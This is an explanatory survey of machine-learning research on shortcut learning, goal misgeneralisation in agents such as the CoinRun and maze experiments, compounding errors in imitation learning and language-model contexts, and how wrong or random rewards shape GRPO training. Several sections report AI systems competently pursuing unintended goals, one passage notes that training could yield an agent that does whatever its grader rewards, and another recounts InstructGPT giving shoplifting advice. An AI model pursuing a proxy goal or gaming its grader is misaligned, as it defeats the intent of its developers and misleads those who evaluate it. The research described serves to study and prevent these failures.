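The shortcut didn't always form. When the researchers attached code-like tags to the mathematics problems instead, the model didn't start running needless code on factual questions. Yang and colleagues suggest that a model links a cue to a tool only after it has learned to use the tool well. In their runs, accuracy rose from about 45% to 75% on factual questions but hardly moved on mathematics. They compared only two tasks, though. The tag's meaning also mattered. Code-like tags on the factual questions raised needless searches by at most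 3.5 percentage points, presumably because the model didn't already associate such tags with searching.

To fix this, Yang and colleagues had a second language model judge whether each tool call was necessary, and subtracted 0.5 from the reward for each unnecessary one. On the same school-level problems, the search rate fell to 0.2% with or without the tag. Again, this worked because the researchers knew which behaviour to penalise.

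Correcting a shortcut after training is harder because the trained model doesn't contain all the necessary information. In *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026) study methods that rewrite each input with the shortcut changed and take a weighted average of the model's answers. They prove that some set of weights gives the best possible predictor that doesn't depend on the shortcut. But those weights depend on the training data, and in general the model and unlabelled examples aren't enough to determine them. The researchers' practical method, which chooses among several sets of weights, performed nearly as well as models fine-tuned on data without the shortcut.

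### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

An agent can learn a wrong goal in the same way that a classifier learns a shortcut. In the best-known example, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. They trained it on many different levels, always with the coin at the far right. When they then put the coin in random places, the agent still dodged the obstacles and ran to the end of the level, generally ignoring the coin.

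The reward had been correct throughout, and the agent received it only for getting the coin. But "go right" had always earned the same reward as "get the coin". Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment and found that their agent scored almost the same when the coin was invisible, so it apparently got most of its coins by bumping into them.

Having thousands of different levels didn't prevent this, because the coin was in the same place in all of them. When Langosco and colleagues randomized its position in just 2% of the training levels, their agent missed the coin far less often, and larger shares helped further. Shah and colleagues placed the coin at random within the last fifth of each level, and the agent learned to find it anywhere. More variation was needed in a maze, where an agent trained to find cheese near the upper-right corner kept heading for the corner unless the area where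 the cheese could appear during training was quite large.

Goal misgeneralisation differs from plain incompetence in that the agent keeps its skills after the shift. Shah and colleagues show both failures in one agent, which nobody had designed to fail. It earned rewards for visiting coloured spheres in a hidden order. In training it often had a partner that knew the order, so it learned to follow. When the researchers flipped its view upside down, it got stuck, which is incompetence. When they gave it a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, it skilfully followed that partner past every obstacle and was penalised repeatedly. It did far worse than an agent moving at random, even though it could observe its own rewards.

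Shah and colleagues define the failure by two conditions in the new setting. The system must still be capable of the intended task, meaning that a little further training or a better prompt would let it do the task well, and its behaviour must fit a goal other than the intended one. Extra skill can therefore be harmful. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that if an agent plans towards a wrong goal, a more accurate model of the world helps it to reach that goal.

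This can also happen without reinforcement learning. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten worked examples of a conversation about sums such as j + o − 6. In each, the computer asked for the values of two unknown letters before it answered. Gopher handled sums with one or three unknowns well. But when the sum was 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?", despite an instruction to give the answer once all the values were known. Every example had included a question before the answer, so the rule "ask at least one question, then answer" fitted them as well as "ask for what you need" did.

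A learner's own actions can also cause distribution shift. In one game, an agent destroys all the monsters and then keeps collecting shields it no longer needs.

It can be hard to tell whether a model learned the wrong goal from correct rewards or the rewards themselves were wrong. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained on human ratings, gave detailed advice on shoplifting. Shah and colleagues thought it might have learned to be informative from harmless questions and carried this over to harmful ones. However, OpenAI had told its raters to put helpfulness ahead of harmlessness, so the raters may have rewarded such answers.

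*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* proves that when two goals call for the same behaviour in training, an agent that competently pursues the wrong one is also a perfect solution to the training task, so training could produce it. Training could also produce an agent that does whatever its grader rewards, since that agent fits any training reward. The proof shows that such agents exist, but not how often training will find one. Shah and colleagues likewise say that their examples are little guide to how common the problem is, because they designed many of them to fail.

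### Whether behaviour can show a goal

Researchers may be reading these goals into the behaviour. The CoinRun agent may only be following habits that happen to move it to the right, and any behaviour fits more than one goal. Langosco and colleagues note that the goal "run to the tall wall at the end" would explain their results as well as "go right".

Shah and colleagues accept part of the objection. They follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, in which something has a goal if treating it as goal-directed describes its behaviour well. Under their definition, an agent can have a goal without desiring it or storing a representation of it, and several goals can fit the same agent.

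Langosco and colleagues reply with a formal test. They compare two explanations of the path τ that an agent takes. In one, the agent is pursuing some reward R. In the other, it is a "device" that follows a fixed rule d without aiming at anything. Each explanation gives the path a probability:

p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R)·η(R), summed over possible rewards

p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d)·η(d), summed over possible rules

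Here η is the weight of each reward or rule before the path is seen. The agent's goal has misgeneralised if the agent earns little reward in the new setting and p_agent is, on average, higher than p_device. Something heading for the wrong square is much more likely to take an efficient path there than an arbitrary rule is. In a small grid world, the test gave a probability of 0.9999 that a policy heading for the goal's old position was an agent, and 0.07 for a policy that had memorised one route and moved randomly elsewhere.

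Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that the test has limits. Someone has to choose the weights, and the sums quickly become impossible to compute in larger environments. For CoinRun, they didn't apply the formula but ran an experiment in which the agent could pass through the wall at the end of the level. The agent went through and kept going right all 114 times it reached the wall, which counts against the idea that its goal was to reach the wall. But the part of the system that estimates future reward gave its highest estimates just before the wall, so two parts of the same system had learned different substitutes for the coin.

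The objection is right that behaviour in one setting can't single out a goal. But if we attribute a goal to an agent, we can predict what it will do in other settings, and experiments like this one can show those predictions to be false. That is enough to make the word "goal" useful in practice, whether or not the agent wants anything.

### Training on the situations that separate two goals

Even if varied training levels cure the problem, designers still have to know what to vary. Shah and colleagues suggest that a system could keep several rules that fit the training data and ask a person whenever the rules give different answers. A system that acts only when all the rules give the same answer may be too cautious to be useful. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) describes a training process that searches for situations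 that reveal a wrong goal.

Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises average reward over the training levels. Suppose an agent can earn between 0 and 1 in each maze, and the cheese is in the corner in 99% of them. An agent that always goes to the corner falls at most 0.01 short of the best possible average. Training is never perfect, and if it gets within 0.02 of that best, it may well have produced this agent. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that, in general, the wrong goal can survive training whenever the share of levels that expose it is no larger than the allowed shortfall from the best average.

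Their alternative uses regret, which is the gap between the best possible reward in a level and what the agent earned there:

regret(π, level) = best possible reward in the level − reward of policy π

Minimax regret training minimizes the largest regret over all levels. One part of the program, the adversary, selects levels where the agent's regret is high, and the agent trains on those. When the cheese is elsewhere, an agent that heads for the corner can have a regret of up to 1, so the adversary will keep choosing such mazes, however rare they are. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that an agent within 0.02 of the optimum by this measure would also be within 0.02 of the best average reward under any mixture of the possible levels. The method resembles Sagawa and colleagues' training on the worst group, but doesn't need anyone to label the groups. Using regret instead of the lowest reward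 also keeps the adversary from choosing mazes that no agent could solve.

In experiments with three small maze games, training for average reward produced the wrong goal in two games unless the right and wrong goals called for different behavior in about 10% of the levels. In the third game, 1% was enough. In the game where the cheese was usually in the corner, all the regret-based methods produced the right goal when 1% of the levels distinguished the two goals, and some did so with fewer.

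The main practical weakness of this approach is that regret is hard to estimate, because doing so requires knowing how well the agent could have done. In a game about collecting keys to open chests, one regret-based method did worse than ordinary training because its estimates were poor. With exact regret, the same method worked in all three games at every non-zero share of revealing levels the researchers tried. The approach also assumes that developers can generate the revealing situations and that the reward is correct in them, and both conditions are harder to meet in a hospital than in a maze.

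### Predicting which goal an agent will learn

Regret training is meant to prevent an agent from learning the wrong goal. It would also help to know in advance which goal a given course of training will produce. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach yellow diagonal lines, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so it had generalised by colour instead of shape, which no one could have predicted from the training data.

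Brown and Young (2026) attempt such predictions in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained 298 agents to reach objects such as a red cross or a blue ring in mazes. Some agents had one goal throughout training, while others had a second goal in a later stage. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects, covering 276 pairs, and recorded which object it reached first.

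The choices were surprisingly consistent. Brown and Young used part of the data to score each object for each agent, and the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often in 89.7% of the remaining pairs. Shape generally influenced the choices more than colour did. Langosco and colleagues' maze agent showed the opposite, so such preferences probably depend on the particular objects and network. Goals from the first stage of training also still influenced agents after the second.

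Brown and Young's method, latent policy gradients, replaces a network of 4.8 million parameters with ten hidden numbers that represent what the agent values. It then simulates how training would change them. In a simplified version where features don't affect each other, each feature has a salience (how readily the agent learns to value it) and a hidden number w. The value of a feature is its salience times w, and an object's value is the sum of its features' values. Training on a goal until it settles changes the hidden numbers by

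w ← w + ((c − v)/|s|²)·s

where v is the goal's current value, c is the value at which training settles, and s lists the saliences of the goal's features, with zeros for features it lacks.

Suppose shapes have a salience of 2, colours have a salience of 1, c is 5 and every w starts at zero. Training on a red cross gives s the entries 2 for "cross" and 1 for "red", so |s|² is 5 and w takes the same values as s. A cross is then worth 2 × 2 = 4, and the colour red is worth 1. The model converts the difference between two objects' values, D, into a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−D)) of choosing the more valuable one. Offered a blue cross (worth 4) and a red ring (worth 1), the agent would pick the cross in about 95% of the runs in which it reaches either object.

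If the same agent is then trained on a red ring, it already values red at 1, so training has to add only 4 more. The value of red rises to 1.8 and that of the ring to 3.2, while the cross keeps its value of 4. Offered a blue cross and a blue ring, the agent would still choose the cross 69% of the time, although its most recent training rewarded only rings. If red had started at 0, the ring's value would have reached 4. Brown and Young found that old goals also persisted in their agents, and that a feature an agent already valued left less room for it to value a new one.

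The full method also allows training on one feature to change the value of another. It uses 57 fitted numbers, shared by all 298 agents. It predicted choices better than the simpler models Brown and Young compared it with. When they fitted it only to agents with one stage of training, it still predicted the preferences of agents with two. A version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well, so order seems to matter less than which goals the agent has trained on. These results come from small mazes and one type of network, with one training run per agent. Brown and Young have not yet tried the method on language models.

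## Mistakes that lead to further mistakes in a sequence of actions

In the maze and coin experiments, researchers changed the agent's surroundings, but a system that acts step by step can also change its own surroundings. For example, a car may learn to steer from recordings of a careful driver, which nearly always show the car in the middle of its lane. If the trained system steers slightly too far to the right, the car ends up near the kerb, where the recordings don't show what to do. The system is then more likely to make another mistake, which may take the car even further from the situations in the recordings.

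Imitation learning is learning from demonstrations. Its simplest form, behaviour cloning, is ordinary supervised training on the situations an expert encountered and the actions the expert took in them.

### How the cost grows with the length of the task

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad this can get. Suppose that in the situations the expert encounters, the learner picks a different action with probability ε. The task has H steps, and each step costs between 0 and 1. Then the learner's expected total cost exceeds the expert's by at most

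εH²

Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, give a short version of the argument. The learner makes its first mistake at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1). At worst, it never gets back on course and pays the full cost of 1 at each of the H − t + 1 steps that are left. The expected extra cost is then

Σ ε(1 − ε)^(t−1)·(H − t + 1), summed over t from 1 to H

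Each of the H terms is at most εH, so the total is at most εH². The total also can't exceed H, because there are only H steps.

With ε = 0.001 and H = 100, the bound is 10, about twice the actual sum of 4.9. If a system recovers at once from every mistake, only the mistaken steps count, and their expected number is εH = 0.1. Doubling the length of the task doubles that number to 0.2 but raises the bound to 40.

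Many systems fall somewhere between these extremes. Suppose that a system that is off course at one step has a probability r of still being off course at the next. The probability of being off course then follows the error recursion almost exactly, with r as the amplification factor and ε as the fresh error. With ε = 0.001:

| Chance of staying off course (r) | Expected steps off course in 100 | In 1,000 |
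|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.1 | 1 |
| 50% | 0.2 | 2 |
| 90% | 0.9 | 9.8 |
| 100% | 4.9 | 368 |

Even a 10% chance of recovery at each step is enough to make the cost roughly proportional to the length of the task.

### Asking the expert about the learner's mistakes

A learner can't recover if it has never seen how. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, therefore proposed a method called DAgger (for "dataset aggregation"), which collects examples from the situations the learner gets itself into:

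1. The expert performs the task, and the developers record each situation together with the expert's action.
2. The developers train a policy to copy those actions.
3. They let the policy perform the task and record the situations it reaches, including those its mistakes lead to.
4. The expert says what to do in each of these situations.
5. The developers add the answers to the dataset, train a new policy on everything collected so far, and go back to step 3.

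After a set number of rounds, they keep the policy that does best in validation. In the car example, step 3 produces situations near the kerb, and in step 4 the driver labels them "steer left". The expert can also share control during the early rounds, since a poor policy may reach situations that a better one never would. Ross and colleagues found that giving the expert control in the first round only often worked best.

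With enough rounds and data, the extra cost is at most about uεH, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. The bound comes from starting with the expert in control of the whole task and handing over one more step at a time to the learner. Each of the H handovers adds at most u, and only if the learner and the expert disagree, which happens with probability ε. If ε is 0.001 and H is 100, the bound is 0.1 for u = 1 and 0.3 for u = 3. If one wrong action can ruin all 100 steps, u is 100 and the bound is 10 again. This ε isn't quite comparable with the earlier one, though, because it is the error rate in situations the learner reaches, which may be harder than those in the expert's demonstrations.

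Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a kart-racing game and on Super Mario Bros., where it outperformed earlier methods. However, it is demanding for human experts. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023) note in *How to Guide Your Learner* that someone who labels actions without being in control gets no direct feedback, so the labels tend to be worse. In their method, the expert takes over whenever the learner's next action would lose more than a threshold c. The extra loss is then at most cH + dεH², where d is the share of steps at which the loss exceeds the threshold and ε is the error rate on the cases where the expert stepped in. With c = 0.001, d = 2% and the same ε and H as before, this bound is 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3. The H² term remains, but it matters little as long as dangerous mistakes are rare.

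### Tasks with no way back

No method can avoid the H² in every task. Rajaraman and colleagues prove that for any learner there is some task on which the extra cost is at least of the order of

S·H²/N

where S is the number of possible states (situations) and N is the number of episodes, or complete runs of the task, from which it learns. This is true even if the learner can question the expert throughout those N episodes, as in DAgger. Behaviour cloning already achieves the same order when the expert always acts the same way in the same state. In the worst case, then, access to the expert brings no improvement beyond a constant factor.

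*Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (Rajaraman, Han and colleagues, 2021) explains where the formula comes from. At each step, the learner has a chance of about S/N of reaching a state in which it has never seen the expert act. It then has to guess, and in the hardest tasks a wrong guess is irreversible. The chance that this has happened by step t is about St/N, and adding these chances over H steps gives a total on the order of S·H²/N. With 10 states and 10,000 episodes, S/N is 0.001, so for 100 steps the formula again gives 10.

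In Ross and Bagnell's example, the cost of a learner with error rate ε grows with εH². But Rajaraman and colleagues note that behaviour cloning would learn that task perfectly from a single demonstration, so the example did not show that behaviour cloning's cost must grow this way.

The limit is lower if the learner knows in advance how each action changes the state, because it can then plan a way back. The order falls to S·H^1.5/N, or from 10 to 1 in the example, and the 2021 analysis proves that the exponent of 1.5 is the best possible in general. Another approach is to consider only tasks where mistakes are recoverable, meaning that u is small. *On the Value of Interaction and Function Approximation in Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Han and colleagues, 2021) studies this condition, under which DAgger has a better guarantee than behaviour cloning. But advice can't help after an unrecoverable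 mistake, such as driving off a cliff, and Liu and colleagues warn that the condition often fails where a single action can be disastrous.

Plain imitation can also avoid the H² growth in error without querying the expert. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) cites a 2024 result by Foster and colleagues that longer tasks need not make imitation any worse if the learner minimises the usual −log p loss.

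In a simple case, the limit on how often a learner departs from an expert doesn't depend on episode length. The expert always acts the same way in the same situation, and the learner has M candidate policies, one of which is the expert's. The learner discards every candidate that disagrees with any action in n demonstrations. A candidate that would depart from the expert at least once in more than a share q of episodes has a probability below e^(−qn) of matching all n demonstrations. So with probability at least 1 − δ, every remaining candidate departs from the expert in at most a share ln(M/δ)/n of episodes. With a million candidates, 1,000 demonstrations and δ = 0.01, this limit is 1.8%, whether an episode has 10 steps or 10,000.

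A longer ruined episode may still lose more reward, but the total loss then grows with H, not H². This is consistent with the lower bound, because in Rajaraman and colleagues' setting the right action in a given state can differ at every step, so the number of candidate policies grows exponentially with H, and ln M grows in proportion to H. Long tasks are therefore much easier to imitate if the same rule applies throughout.

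### Small errors in continuous actions

In all these results, error means how often the learner's action differs from the expert's. This measure doesn't work for a steering angle, because the angle can take any value and the learner will almost never match the expert's exactly. The outcome depends instead on whether small deviations shrink or grow.

Simchowitz and colleagues study systems that look safe because any disturbance dies away exponentially fast. They prove that in some tasks on these systems, a smooth, deterministic policy's errors in use will exceed its errors on the expert's data by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of steps, H. For example, if deviations grow by 10% per step, a deviation of 0.001 becomes about 14 after 100 steps.

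The proof uses two systems, each with its own expert. Each expert's corrections keep its own system stable but would destabilise the other, and the demonstrations don't contain enough information to tell the systems apart. Doing nothing would be safe in both, but it wouldn't copy the expert. Any corrections the learner adopts amplify deviations in one of the systems. In a simulation of such a task, sending no control signals eventually worked better than any trained policy.

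The proof doesn't apply to policies that commit to several actions at once, or to diffusion policies, which construct each action from random noise. Both kept errors smaller in the simulation. Varied demonstrations can also prevent errors from growing exponentially, even with behaviour cloning. But if the system itself is unstable, no method that learns only by watching the expert can avoid exponential growth in the worst case.

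### Why robots act without looking

Many robots predict a sequence of movements and carry out part of it "open loop", meaning without using new camera images, sometimes for as long as a second. The usual explanation for this practice is that making fewer decisions leaves fewer chances for errors to compound. Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* and found that another cause mattered more.

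Their policies took the two latest camera frames as input and predicted 15 actions, and the researchers varied how many of these the robot carried out before replanning from new frames. With human demonstrations, an intermediate number worked best in all four simulated tasks. But when the demonstrations came from an automated expert whose actions depended only on information the policy also had, replanning after every action worked best. Human demonstrators pause, remember what they have tried and follow plans that the camera doesn't record. Two frames don't show how long a pause has lasted, so a robot that replans constantly may line up a table leg over and over without ever picking it up. Carrying out more actions before replanning gets the robot past such points.

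Zeng and colleagues then tried to reduce compounding errors directly, on a task in which the robot screws a leg into a table top. If these errors were the main reason for acting open loop, reducing them should have made short stretches work better. They first varied the number of demonstrations. With only 100, compounding seemed important, because even the policy trained on the simpler automated expert did best with four actions at a time. Between 200 and 1,000 demonstrations, the best number of actions barely changed. They also ran three rounds of a DAgger variant in which the expert took over from the point where a failed attempt had gone wrong. This fixed basic failures such as missed insertions but barely changed the best number of actions. They saw no change when the expert's behaviour depended on hidden plans and pauses.

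A longer memory made a difference. With 16 or 20 frames, policies trained on human demonstrations did best when they took a new observation after one or two actions. When trained on 1,000 demonstrations from the automated expert with hidden plans, the best long-memory policy succeeded 93.2% of the time, against 90.6% for the best policy with two frames.

The direct tests of compounding cover only one task, and some evidence conflicts with their results. Zeng and colleagues cite earlier work by Zhang and colleagues in which long open-loop stretches helped on another task, even though the policy could see everything the expert used. They suspect that the policy had too little training data, or that the expert distorted the result because it succeeded only about 70% of the time. Their findings are compatible with the exponential growth in Simchowitz and colleagues' proof, because the proof covers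 the worst case and not how often it occurs.

### How far a language model can get without a mistake

Language models also begin as imitators, because they first learn to predict the next word of existing text. When a model generates text, it continues from text that it has partly written itself, including any mistakes it has made.

If a model gets each step right with probability p, and a single mistake ruins the task, it completes H steps with probability p^H. Setting this equal to a chosen success rate s and taking logarithms gives the horizon length, the longest task the model can complete at that rate:

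H(s) = ln s / ln p

| Accuracy per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 90% success |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 6.6 | 1 |
| 99% | 69 | 10 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 105 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 1,054 |

Raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% makes the horizon ten times longer, though the gain looks small on a test of single steps. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* uses this formula to argue that short tests understate progress. The paper also reports how many numbers a model could look up and add in one go with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 reached 2,176 and Claude 4 Sonnet 432, which by the formula correspond to accuracies of about 99.99% and 99.95% per step. Large models that answered without reasoning first, such as DeepSeek-V3, couldn't get past six.

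The formula assumes that the model never corrects a mistake and that its accuracy stays constant. The first assumption is often too pessimistic. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers took reasoning that had led to a right answer, made one step wrong, and had the model continue from there. The model worked around the error without mentioning it in 45% of cases, corrected it in 27%, and reached a wrong answer in 28%. A cruder scoring method put the last figure at 43%. If only 28% of mistakes made a long task fail, the horizon at 99% accuracy would be about 250 steps instead of 69. This is only an illustration, because the experiment used single questions rather than long tasks.

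### Mistakes in a model's own history

Accuracy can also fall during a task instead of staying constant. In the main experiment of *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, a model got a list of common words, each with a number from −99 to 99. At every turn, the researchers named a word, and the model had to add its number to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge. Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time, but even the best open model in this test, with 32 billion parameters, had less than an even chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. At a constant accuracy of 99%, its chance would not have dropped below even until turn 69.

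To find out why, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured the model's accuracy at turn 100. They counted an answer as correct if the model had added properly to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so a planted error didn't automatically make later answers wrong. With a fully correct history, models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100, while smaller models were less accurate than at the start, presumably because the text had become so long. As the share of planted errors rose, accuracy fell in the large models too. The researchers call this self-conditioning, and suggest that a model trained to produce the most likely continuation will continue an error-filled history with more errors.

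Qwen3 models that reason before they answer were not affected by their earlier mistakes, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their written reasoning didn't refer back to those answers, and their history didn't include earlier reasoning. Telling models to check their previous total first worked less well. It helped some of them early on, but the checks used up the available context, and the reasoning models often made mistakes in the checks.

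The researchers also read records of failed attempts by AI agents, and judged that self-conditioning may have played a part in roughly 20% of failures on GAIA (questions for a general assistant), 33% on WebShop (simulated online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks in a text-based world). In these cases, the agents kept repeating earlier mistakes. The figures are rough because deciding which steps were wrong in such tasks is partly a matter of opinion.

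A mistake can also persist without causing any new ones. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, with reasoning switched off, process a ledger of 400 records and number each one. Left alone, it made no counting errors in 8,000 steps. Serval then added 10 to one number in the model's history. In all 20 runs, the model went on counting from the wrong number and was still 10 too high when he checked 16 to 20 steps later. The amplification factor in the error recursion was therefore 1. When he put the correct count before every later message, all 20 runs returned to the correct count within two steps.

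One correction was often not enough. In another experiment, Serval inserted irrelevant text before every record, and the model miscounted in 15 of 20 runs. When he also repeated the correct count each time, it made no counting errors. When he gave the correct count only once, after the first error, 8 of the 15 runs recovered for at least five steps, but 4 of those 8 later went wrong again. In practice, the correct count would have to come from a reliable outside source.

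Serval's results also show that not all late errors come from earlier ones. After step 200, the model made more mistakes in recognising records it had already seen. The increase remained when he counted only steps with no earlier error of any kind, although that left just five late errors on each of the two machines he used.

### When the model has to look at the mistake

Reasoning offers less protection when the earlier mistake concerns the same problem. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, gave reasoning models hard problems together with one or two wrong solutions, and told them to check each solution before writing their own. These are the accuracies on 13 problems from the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics contest:

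| Model | No wrong solution | One | Two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94.2% | 90.4% | 92.3% |
| GPT-5 | 87.5% | 81.7% | 82.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.8% | 55.3% | 40.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.9% | 18.8% | 20.7% |

Most open models lost 10 to 20 points on the mathematics problems. The strongest models lost only a few points, and on some other sets of problems they lost none. The likely reason these results differ from those for the running totals is that a model can do a new addition without considering whether the old ones were right, whereas here it had to study the wrong solution.

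Even when the models were told that a solution was wrong, their new attempts at a puzzle in which players combine four numbers to make 24 were closer to it in structure than attempts made from scratch. When GPT-OSS-20B repeatedly revised its own answers, its accuracy gradually declined. Taking a majority vote among independent attempts, made without access to each other's mistakes, steadily raised accuracy.

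A model's earlier answer can affect its answer to a different question. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) reports experiments that placed a "yes" or "no" in a model's previous turn and measured how this shifted its next answer. In the smallest chat models, ten attention heads (components that carry information from earlier words to later ones) accounted for the whole effect. In models with 70 to 72 billion parameters, the top ten heads accounted for only 28 to 40% of it, so switching off a few heads would probably not remove the effect.

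Commercial models also repeat mistakes that nobody points out. *Pigeonholing* (Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on problems where the conversation already contained a wrong answer, given by the model or suggested by the user. Performance fell by as much as 38% on spatial mathematics and 40% on coding. In smaller models, it fell by at least another 14% as the number of repeated mistakes rose from one to five. Neither these tests nor those by Cheng and colleagues included the leading models of late 2026, so it is unclear how much of the effect remains in those models.

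Starting a new conversation removes the bad history, but also any useful work in it. The alternative is to train models to recover from mistakes. Cheng and colleagues trained models to start over after classifying a solution as wrong, which recovered some but not all of the lost accuracy. Nam and colleagues added artificial mistakes to the conversations used to train small models by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Like DAgger, this gives the model practice in the situations that mistakes create. When the conversation contained errors, these models did 43 to 60% better than models trained the same way without the added mistakes.

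## Wrong rewards, update by update

Starting a new conversation removes the mistakes in a model's context, but a mistake that training has rewarded is in the parameters, so the model carries it into every conversation and can be rewarded for it again in later updates.

### One wrong reward

The standard method for training language models with verifiable rewards is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). It follows the recipe that Davis and Recht describe. The weight of each answer in the update is its advantage, which compares its reward r with the rewards of the whole group of answers to the same question:

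A = (r − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

A positive advantage makes an answer more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely.

Suppose the model writes four answers and one matches the answer key, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. The matching answer gets an advantage of +1.73, and the other three get −0.58 each. Now suppose the question is 7 × 8, the key wrongly lists 54, and the model answers 56 three times and 54 once. The advantages are the same, so the update makes 54 more likely and 56 less likely.

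If the answer in the key were 5,600, no answer would match and all four advantages would be zero, so the model would learn nothing from the question, true or false. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) calls such labels inactive, and calls a wrong label active if the model can produce the wrong answer itself. Even a rare match can have a large effect, because when only one answer in a group of 16 earns the reward, its advantage is √15, or about 3.9.

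### How a rare behaviour takes over

Repeated rewards can turn a rare behaviour into the usual one. In the simplest model, each update multiplies a behaviour's probability by a factor that depends on how much more reward it earns than average. Biologists use the same equation, the replicator equation, to describe natural selection:

change in p per update = s·p·(1 − p)

Here p is the probability of the behaviour, and s is its extra reward over the alternatives multiplied by the learning rate. Growth is slow at first, because p is small, and fastest when p is 0.5. The log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), rise by s at every update. With s = 0.04, a behaviour that starts at 1% reaches 10% after about 60 updates, 50% after 115 and 99% after 230.

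The plain softmax gradient, which adjusts a model's scores directly, starts more slowly. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) derives the equations for a choice between a good and a bad answer. With the plain gradient, p changes in proportion to [p(1 − p)]², because an answer the model seldom writes contributes little to the update. GRPO partly makes up for this by dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards, which is small when the rewarded answer is rare. If only the behaviour in question earns a reward, the exponent falls from 2 to 1.5.

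The table compares the three rules for a behaviour that starts at 1%. With the learning rates used here, each rule raises the log-odds by 0.04 per update when p is 50%.

| Update rule | Updates to reach 10% | To reach 50% | To reach 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replicator equation | 60 | 115 | 230 |
| GRPO | 180 | 246 | 492 |
| Plain softmax gradient | 593 | 676 | 1,352 |

These figures describe the average course of training. When 1% of samples show the behaviour, about 85% of groups of 16 contain no example of it, so luck affects when the growth begins.

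### Random mistakes by the checker

A checker can make two kinds of mistake. A false positive accepts a wrong answer, and a false negative rejects a right one. If these happen at random, with rates FP and FN, a right answer earns 1 − FN on average and a wrong answer earns FP. The difference is

J = 1 − FP − FN

With 10% false positives and 20% false negatives, J is 0.7. In Rad and colleagues' model, right answers take over if J is above zero, wrong answers take over if it is below zero, and the rewards favor neither if it is zero. While J is positive, noise slows learning but doesn't change the outcome. Rad and colleagues added noise to the rewards of a 3-billion-parameter model learning to write Python, and its accuracy rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative.

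*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of such errors, and the experiments partly support this. In one experiment, Lv and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with the rewards flipped on 40% of the questions, which makes J 0.2. Its score on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, still rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% without the flips. With 50% flipped, which makes J zero, the model learned nothing.

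However, a Llama model in the same study collapsed at 30%, where J is still 0.4. In other experiments, random flips lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending mainly on the model. When the number of updates is fixed, slower learning can lower the final score. Many developers also penalise the model for moving away from its starting point. With this penalty, performance can settle at a level that depends on J, and more training then doesn't close the gap.

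### Gains from worthless rewards

Other experiments seemed to show that the checker hardly mattered. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model, with several kinds of reward. It scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before this training.

| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| A wrong answer that the model often gave | 24.1 |
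| The toss of a coin | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required format | 13.8 |

A coin toss contains no information about which answers are right, so the average advantage of every answer is zero and, by the formula above, so is J. Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to clipping, a feature of GRPO that stops pushing a word's probability once it has changed by a set proportion, such as 20%. At that setting, a word that starts at 5% gets no upward push beyond 6%. A word that starts at 90% can never rise by 20%, so the upper limit never applies to it, although the lower limit does. Random pushes up and down therefore leave a small net push towards words that the model already favours.

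One such habit that was useful in this model was writing Python code, which it did in 65% of its answers although it could not run the code. Those answers were right 60.9% of the time, against 28.0% for the rest. Random rewards raised the share of answers with code to over 90%. Simply making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score by 15 points. Without clipping, random rewards no longer reliably increased the use of code, though some runs improved by chance. Random and wrong rewards usually failed to improve Llama and OLMo models, which lacked this habit or were bad at it.

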